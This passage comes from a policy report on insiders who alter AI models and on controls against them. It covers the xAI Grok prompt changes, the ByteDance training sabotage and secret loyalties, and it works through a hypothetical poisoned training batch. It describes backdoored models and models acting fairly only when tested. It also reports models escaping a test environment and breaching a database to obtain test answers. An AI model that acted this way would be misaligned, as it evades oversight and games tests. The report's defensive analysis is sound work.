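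Direct tampering with finished weights is easier to detect if it is crude. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record each one's performance, so a sudden drop stands out. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone replacing the whole model with one they trained separately. A company can detect this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the model in use with that of the approved one. This doesn't work during training, because the weights change at every step.

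Staff might be able to falsify test results without changing the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how an AI model could sabotage research by adjusting a few numbers or burying inconvenient findings. A member of staff could do the same. This is hard to catch in research because nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

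### Grok's standing instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has twice blamed staff for changes to the instructions of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025 users found that the instructions told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, according to Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. eWeek reports that he also said code reviewers had missed the change. xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out.

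At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's instructions again. Grok began writing about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company admitted its review process for such changes "was circumvented".

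xAI restored the old instructions. It also promised to publish all of Grok's instructions, tighten its reviews and have a team monitor the chatbot's answers day and night, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

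If xAI's account is right, its two-person rule failed in February because reviewers did not spot a bad change, and in May because someone got around the review. But xAI had an interest in blaming individuals, and it named nobody, so outsiders cannot tell whether a manager had asked for either change. Babuschkin said that Musk had no part in the February change.

Users noticed both changes quickly, in February because they could read the instructions and in May because the answers were so strange. A subtler change might have lasted much longer. The Decoder describes tests in April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation. xAI said that the instructions had not changed, and The Decoder suggests that the company may have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way. The tests suggest that outsiders cannot detect every change by reading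 the published instructions, though nothing shows that an employee made this one without permission.

### Training runs at ByteDance

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024 and sued him that autumn for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). It alleged that he had tampered with code in an internal research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, according to TechNode (2024). Insurance Journal (2024) notes that such a large claim against an intern is unusual in China.

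Rumours put the damage far higher. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024) gave a figure of $10 million in its headline, and posts in China claimed that the interference had affected 8,000 processors. ByteDance called such claims seriously exaggerated and said its main models and online services were unaffected.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, and to forfeit his wages as an intern. It treated his conduct as a breach of contract, not a crime, according to 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026). 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026. By then investors had valued Tian's own AI company at $200 million.

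That month Tian gave his account in a podcast. He admitted using a program written by a GPT model to stop or freeze another intern's programs about five times over roughly ten days. He said he was retaliating because that intern had been stopping other people's work. Former colleagues replied in a long document that the interference had lasted four months and had affected an intern's research project that used about 100 processors, as well as a strategically important video project. 凤凰网 found that two of the three named witnesses it checked were joint first authors of the video project's research, so they were in a position to know but also had a grievance.

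The colleagues also accused Tian of giving his team an openly available model to test as though it were the one his own project had trained. 杨 reports that Tian had not responded to their document by 14 October.

Two years after the dismissal, estimates of how long the interference lasted range from ten days to four months. Large training programs also stop for ordinary reasons, such as faulty hardware, so it is hard to work out afterwards how many of the failures Tian caused.

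Another engineer in China did more lasting damage with a single command. In the summer of 2024, his employer, a Beijing technology company, told his department to move its files off an old group of servers and said it would lose access to them. In September he found that his old password still worked. He logged in and deleted the files of a team that developed AI games, including its training material and its own models. Maintenance staff didn't notice for 17 hours, and by then 89 terabytes were gone. He said he had thought nobody needed the data, but prosecutors concluded that he was making room for an acquaintance's model. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) calls this Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost his appeal.

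### Secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" for attacks that make a model perform worse, and "model subversion" for those that make it serve the attacker while it appears to work normally. They worry most about a form of subversion called a secret loyalty, in which a model has been trained to covertly serve a particular person or group. Unlike a backdoor, which needs a trigger, a sophisticated secret loyalty would lead the model to look for opportunities by itself. If a government used such a model to compare bids for contracts, for instance, the model might slightly favour companies owned by the person or group it served, but judge the bids fairly whenever it appeared to be under test.

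Experiments have demonstrated the simpler kinds of subversion. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne describe a more recent experiment in which an AI model failed to filter out poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

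The case for sophisticated secret loyalties rests on argument. Banerjee and Aarne say that present models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to scheme for someone in this way, but could gain them soon. They are also unsure whether anyone could instil such a loyalty through public pre-training data, because it may require precise changes to the model's behaviour. If it does, people with access to later stages of training pose the greatest risk.

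Their judgement of what models can do may soon be out of date. According to Transformer, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into another company's database to get the answers to a test. The models acted with considerable independence, but the incident does not show that they had a lasting hidden loyalty to anyone.

### Who might install one

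Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers and rate insiders "moderately likely", though the two overlap because a state can recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne name junior researchers and engineers as a risk because they work directly with data, training code and weights and attract less notice than executives. Anthropic said in February 2026 that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more security than it had yet achieved, as Delaney and colleagues point out.

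Senior executives pose a different problem because they can often override security rules, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal inquiries. Banerjee and Aarne think the temptation to make a model secretly loyal would be strongest if one company's models suddenly became far more capable than anyone else's. A chief executive could then use such a model to sway public debate or government policy. They cite Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents. Those cases show that companies can hide serious wrongdoing from outsiders for years, but none involved altering an AI model.

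An executive would also need help, because few train models themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that the work takes five engineers who understand its purpose, and that each independently has a 30% chance of exposing it. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If AI systems did most of the work and only one engineer had to know, the chance of secrecy would rise to 70%. Automation is already removing some of the people who might object. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. An executive might also give each engineer a harmless-looking part of the job, so that none had anything to report.

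It can also be hard to say whether an executive has done something unauthorised, since a chief executive may be entitled to decide that a chatbot should avoid certain topics or recommend the company's products. Banerjee and Aarne define a breach to include secret changes as well as unauthorised ones, so a loyalty hidden from users and the board would count even if the chief executive ordered it. They accept that the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is already blurred in human organisations. An expert quoted in Newsday after the May incident at xAI said it was "awfully easy" for those in charge of such systems to manipulate the version of the truth that users receive.

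American law is also uncertain. Prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act if a foreign government is involved. Otherwise they would probably turn to the main computer crime statute, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested whether it covers employees who subverted a model through access they legitimately held.

### Altering a model and stealing one

A thief has to get something out of the company. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files to a personal account, and Abdulrahman Alfozan allegedly recorded meetings at OpenAI. A company can watch for large uploads and search for recorders, but an insider can alter a model without taking anything off the company's servers.

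A staff member may also alter a model in one small act, such as changing a reward signal or adding a set of examples. This may create only one log entry, which a random sample of the log will probably miss. A reviewer who does see the entry may not recognise it as misuse, because people who train models change data, code and settings every day, and many of their honest experiments make a model worse.

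Even after the company finds the unwanted behaviour, it may be unsure whether someone planted it. Reese and colleagues report that models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts from ordinary data, and that attackers may be able to exploit these like planted ones. An investigator who finds a hidden weakness therefore needs to know who changed what, and why, before accusing anyone.

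In other respects, altering a model is harder than stealing it. The insider has to predict how the change will affect the model, and the effect has to survive further training, testing and scrutiny by users, who exposed both changes to Grok. A thief succeeds as soon as a copy arrives. Whoever holds the copy can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't get it back. A developer that discovers an alteration can withdraw the model at once, although repairing it requires an earlier copy that the developer has good reason to trust.

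## Choosing controls for staff who can alter AI models

AI developers have published far more about keeping their models secret (confidentiality) than about keeping them unaltered (integrity). Some controls serve both aims, since a person who cannot open a file of model weights can neither copy nor replace it. But a limit on uploads does not stop an engineer from altering a model in place.

### RAND's five security levels

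*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger kind of attacker. Level 1 should stop an amateur who spends a few days and up to $1,000, and level 5 should stop a state's top-priority operation with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The report puts insiders at level 3 with criminal gangs because robust defences against the two take a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

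*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the know-how behind models, such as training methods. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Attackers | Main measures against insiders that it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | None specifically |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Departure procedures, security training, protected whistleblowing |
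| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Screening of new staff, spot checks, software that flags unusual behaviour, administrator rights that expire |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups | Two-person access to the most sensitive know-how, compulsory holidays, job rotation, checks on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Top-priority state operations | Government-style clearances, no remote work on protected know-how, travel restrictions, living quarters on site |

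The levels are based mainly on the judgement of 20 experts, not on tests of the measures. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but disagreed about whether the stricter measures justified the burden on research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a level for any company.

The study also covers only confidentiality, and discusses integrity only where it affects secrecy. It lists poisoned training data as a way to make a model leak secrets, not as a way to change the model's advice. Two-person access and expiring rights would also restrict someone who wanted to alter a model, but searching people at the exit would not.

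### What the developers have said

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its most capable models. It described more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for access to model weights, and said they mainly targeted sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic amended its safety policy that same month to exclude "sophisticated insiders", and insiders compromised by a state, from the attackers ASL-3 had to withstand, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. These are the people best placed to replace a model. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not yet stop such insiders. The two-party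 rule may still make misuse harder for them, but Anthropic did not promise that it would be enough to stop them.

Anthropic has also begun work on integrity. The October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap reports that the company now digitally signs all internal traffic to and from its models. The signatures have so far caught one harmless fault. The company has also built a prototype that checks whether an answer came from a particular set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the project exists because an attacker might modify a finished model to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker.

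Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious conduct by people or other AI systems. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes such goals as public targets, not binding commitments.

OpenAI's recent statements, which follow the July 2026 break-in by its own models, are mostly about restraining AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company reduced permanent access rights and was improving its security logs. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that OpenAI proposed in September for one stage of training, including manual checks of training data and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can edit them. Both measures would also help against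 a dishonest employee.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's levels for models that reach dangerous capabilities, and it also focuses on the theft of weights. Google's rule that its data centres run only reviewed programs would protect more directly against tampering if it covered training code and finished models.

### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

*OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (Reuters, carried by NDTV, November 2026) describes complaints that staff made to OpenAI's leaders and board. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one repository. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work was in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository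 held no model weights.

The complaint about the repository concerns read access, but it is also somewhat relevant to alteration, because an insider who can read the training code can learn which checks an altered example must pass. In a complaint more directly about alteration, three people said that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments for testing models, and that the company did not always check these changes for security problems. Someone who can alter a testing tool may be able to alter the results. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

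The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* reports that, months before the July break-in, two employees emailed executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could come out on time. The newspaper saw the messages, so this warning is better supported than complaints known only from anonymous accounts.

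OpenAI told the *Times* that it took security concerns seriously but recognised "a need to move faster". It told Reuters that it had invested heavily in protection against insiders and other threats, and that its recent actions showed its security programme was working. One of Reuters' sources said an executive had moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work in August.

### One altered batch of training data

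Stefan prepares post-training data at a fictional AI company. In March he adds 400 examples to a set of 200,000. In each one, a user asks which payroll software to buy, and the answer gives sensible reasons for choosing a product from a company his wife partly owns. His employer plans to release the model in June.

The table rates seven controls against this change. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

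| Control | Alteration points it covers | Chance of exposing Stefan's batch before release |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with write access | All of them, but the remaining staff can still make changes | None, because adding data is his job |
| Two-person approval | Code, instructions and filters; less reliably data, weights and test results | Good if the reviewer sees the examples sorted by topic |
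| Logs he cannot edit | All of them, after the event | Poor |
| Signed records | Unapproved data, code, weights, instructions or filters | Good only if he adds the examples after approval |
| Independent re-testing | Changes in behaviour that the tests happen to measure, and false test results | Fair if the tests ask many questions about payroll software |
| Departure procedures | All of them, for people who are leaving | Poor unless he resigns before June |
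| Protected reporting | All of them, if somebody knows | Depends on who knows about his wife's company |

### Write access and approval

Write access is permission to change a file as well as read it. In the human cases, people used access they should have lost, as the Beijing engineer did with his old password. There is much less evidence that authorising fewer people reduces sabotage, and the NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of people it authorised.

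Anthropic's 2024 plans include research tools that do not give staff direct access to weights, and temporary access with the fewest permissions a task needs. These measures would stop Stefan from replacing the model. The company can also limit him to his own part of the training data, but he may need only 400 examples.

The evidence for two-person approval is stronger where the reviewer can read the change, as colleagues did with the logic bombs at Fannie Mae and Medco. A chatbot's instructions are short enough to read in full, so reviewing changes to them takes little effort, although two-person approval failed twice at xAI.

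This evidence applies to training data only by analogy, because code that deletes a server looks dangerous, whereas each of Stefan's 400 examples is reasonable advice. If a second engineer reads a random 1% of the 200,000 examples, she has a 98% chance of seeing at least one of his. If she would find only one in 100 of his examples suspicious, her chance of catching him falls to about 4%. Sorting the examples by topic would help her much more, because she would see 400 answers recommending the same product and could ask where they came from.

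Anthropic planned to check a representative sample of its post-training data and reward signals for glaring conflicts with the principles it sets for its Claude models. It later stopped running the check routinely because it had found nothing beyond what existing reviews were already catching. Either the data was clean or the check could not detect a careful alteration. Anthropic could find out which by having someone plant a few hundred harmless altered examples and seeing whether any of its reviews caught them.

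### Logs and signed records

A log of changes to training data works much like any other log, so the evidence from other insider cases applies fairly well. Logs are good for identifying a saboteur, but usually only after somebody has noticed the damage. Stefan's log entry for a batch he added in March would look routine, because his account adds one every week. If a customer complained in November, the company could use that entry to trace the batch to him within hours, provided that he could not delete it.

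A signed record of a whole training run lists the data, code, settings and starting weights, each with a digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. A separate system signs the list with a secret key that the training staff do not hold. Before release, another check compares the model with its record and blocks the release if anything is missing or different.

Suppose Stefan gets a clean batch approved and then adds his 400 examples. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the training run does not start. If a colleague approved the batch with the examples already in it, the record will show nothing wrong. The company can still use the record in the repair, to list every model it trained on the batch and find the last one it trained without it.

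The closest working example is Google's check on the programs in its data centres. Google has described how the check works, but no public case shows it stopping an insider. Software is also an imperfect comparison for AI models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reproducible builds at level 4. In a reproducible build, someone else can turn the same code into an identical program, which confirms that nobody tampered with it. A developer usually can't do this with a large model, because small differences in how thousands of processors order their calculations produce slightly different weights, and a second run could cost as much as the first. The developer therefore has to record the training as it happens and trust the system that makes the record.

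### Independent re-testing

People who did not train a model can test the exact version the company intends to release, using questions the training staff have not seen. This guards against false test results as well as changes to the model.

Volkswagen's emissions fraud is a good precedent for independent checks. Its cars detected the official laboratory test and ran more cleanly during it, but researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road and found levels far above the legal limit. The Indonesian road experiment also supports such checks. Models are harder to check than cars, which have only a few pollutants to measure. A model can give biased advice on any subject, and a backdoor may stay dormant until someone uses the right phrase.

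Suppose that five payroll products are equally good, and that an unaltered model would recommend each of them 20% of the time. Stefan's examples raise the rate for his wife's product to 30%. If the testers ask 20 questions about payroll software, they can expect six answers in its favour, but an unaltered model would give six or more about one time in five. If they ask 100 questions and get 30 such answers, they would probably notice, because an unaltered model would give that many only about one time in 90. But they would have to think of asking 100 questions about payroll software.

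Testers could improve their chances of catching a tampered model by asking the previous model the same questions and looking for any product, person or political party that the new one treats differently. Some differences will be legitimate improvements, so somebody has to trace the suspicious ones back to the training data.

### Departures and protected reporting

Most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study had already left their organizations, which strongly supports using departure procedures to prevent direct attacks, such as deleting a model. A company should end a leaver's access to training systems, stored weights and instructions at the same time as their email access.

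Altered training data is more like a logic bomb, because it continues to have an effect after the company closes the insider's account. When an employee resigns, someone should re-read the data they added since the last release. This advice is based on an analogy with the logic-bomb cases, and no published case shows a developer finding altered training data this way.

Reporting has the best record of exposing fraud, but many of the tips come from customers and suppliers, who can often see that money or goods are missing. But a business that buys slightly worse payroll software on a chatbot's advice will probably never know. Stefan's colleagues are more likely to notice something, for instance if one of them has met his wife and later sees her company's name in the training data.

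That colleague needs a way to raise concerns without going to Stefan's manager. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that protects staff who report breaches of its safety rules and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to give certain safety staff an anonymous internal channel. It also exempts the company from sharing a report with any officer or director accused in it. But the law is about catastrophic risks, so it would probably not cover a bias towards one brand of payroll software.

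The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring reached top executives, but the employees said that no new security measures followed. Protection from retaliation would not have changed that outcome. Staff who report problems need that protection, but their reports also need to go to someone who can delay a release.

### AI agents with staff permissions

Agents that write code or prepare data often act through an employee's permissions. Anthropic's models already write most of its code, which leaves human reviewers with much more to read. Suppose a team submits 50 changes a week and each takes 20 minutes to review, about 17 hours in all. If agents raise the number to 400, reviewing them with the same care takes about 133 hours, more than three people can do in a full working week.

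Agents also make it harder to tell who did what. If Stefan tells an agent to write his 400 examples, the log may show only his account. If someone finds the examples, he can say that the agent acted on its own. Investigators could not dismiss that excuse after a year in which several companies' agents did act on their own. Each agent therefore needs its own account, and the company should keep the agent's instructions where Stefan cannot edit them. The approval rule also has to treat the person who instructed an agent as the author of the agent's changes. Otherwise Stefan could have an agent submit a change and then approve it himself.

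AI can do some of the reviewing. OpenAI already uses it to check code changes and to sort nearly all security alerts before an analyst sees them, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). A model could read all 200,000 examples in Stefan's set, not just 1%. But if it was trained on the same altered data, it might fail to flag his recommendations. The company should use a model that wasn't trained on that data, such as an older version or another developer's model, and test it with planted examples.

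OpenAI also uses automated monitors on its most capable models when they use tools during training and tests, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. The system looks for unauthorised access, data theft and destructive behaviour, so an agent adding examples to a set that Stefan is allowed to edit would probably not trigger it.

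### Executives who can override the controls

Now suppose Stefan's chief executive gives the order. The chief executive can name an approver who will agree, declare an emergency and tell the security team that the board knows. All seven controls may fail if the people who run them report to the chief executive.

Frauds by senior people last much longer than those by ordinary employees, and one senior insider, Peter Williams, led the investigation into his own thefts. Executives can also weaken controls for commercial reasons. Reuters quoted Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in such a close race.

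Some checks that executives don't control already exist. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also promised to embed independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to propose how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

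Neither arrangement will catch a secret change unless the outsiders see the underlying records. A company could give them a live copy of its release records and logs, and require one of them to co-sign each release. Every emergency override would send them an alert that no executive could switch off. Evaluators could refuse to sign a model whose record was incomplete, without having to judge each training decision.

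This would slow some releases, and the evaluators would become insiders whom someone might bribe for their access. They should therefore be able to read the records and withhold a signature, but not change a model. The company would also need a way to replace a missing evaluator quickly without letting the chief executive choose the substitute.

### Confidential reports to regulators

A developer that published every weakness in its insider defences would help the insiders. Partly for this reason, Anthropic removes details from the public version of its roadmap, although it shows the full version to all full-time employees. Delaney and colleagues propose a confidential headcount of people with access to the riskiest internal models, which is one way to avoid the problem.

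Their headcount would be more useful for integrity if the developer also reported:

- how many people can change training data, weights, instructions or filters without a second person;
- how often staff used an emergency override, and who reviewed it;
- what share of released models had a complete signed record;
- when the company last staged a harmless alteration, and how long its staff took to find it.

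Existing rules partly address insider risk. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to send their security frameworks to the EU's AI Office and to address insider threats. These frameworks describe what a company intends to do, and an override count or a staged test can give some idea of whether it works.

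A regulator would also need the right to inspect. The NSA's report to Congress was much more favorable than what auditors later found at its sites, and an AI company competing for customers and investors has at least as much reason to describe its progress favorably.

The strongest objection is that a file on every developer's weaknesses would attract spies, and regulators' own staff could misuse it. A government might also use the file to get its own changes into a model. Regulators could reduce both dangers by collecting only the counts and test results. The names, system designs and unrepaired faults would stay at the company, where inspectors could read them.
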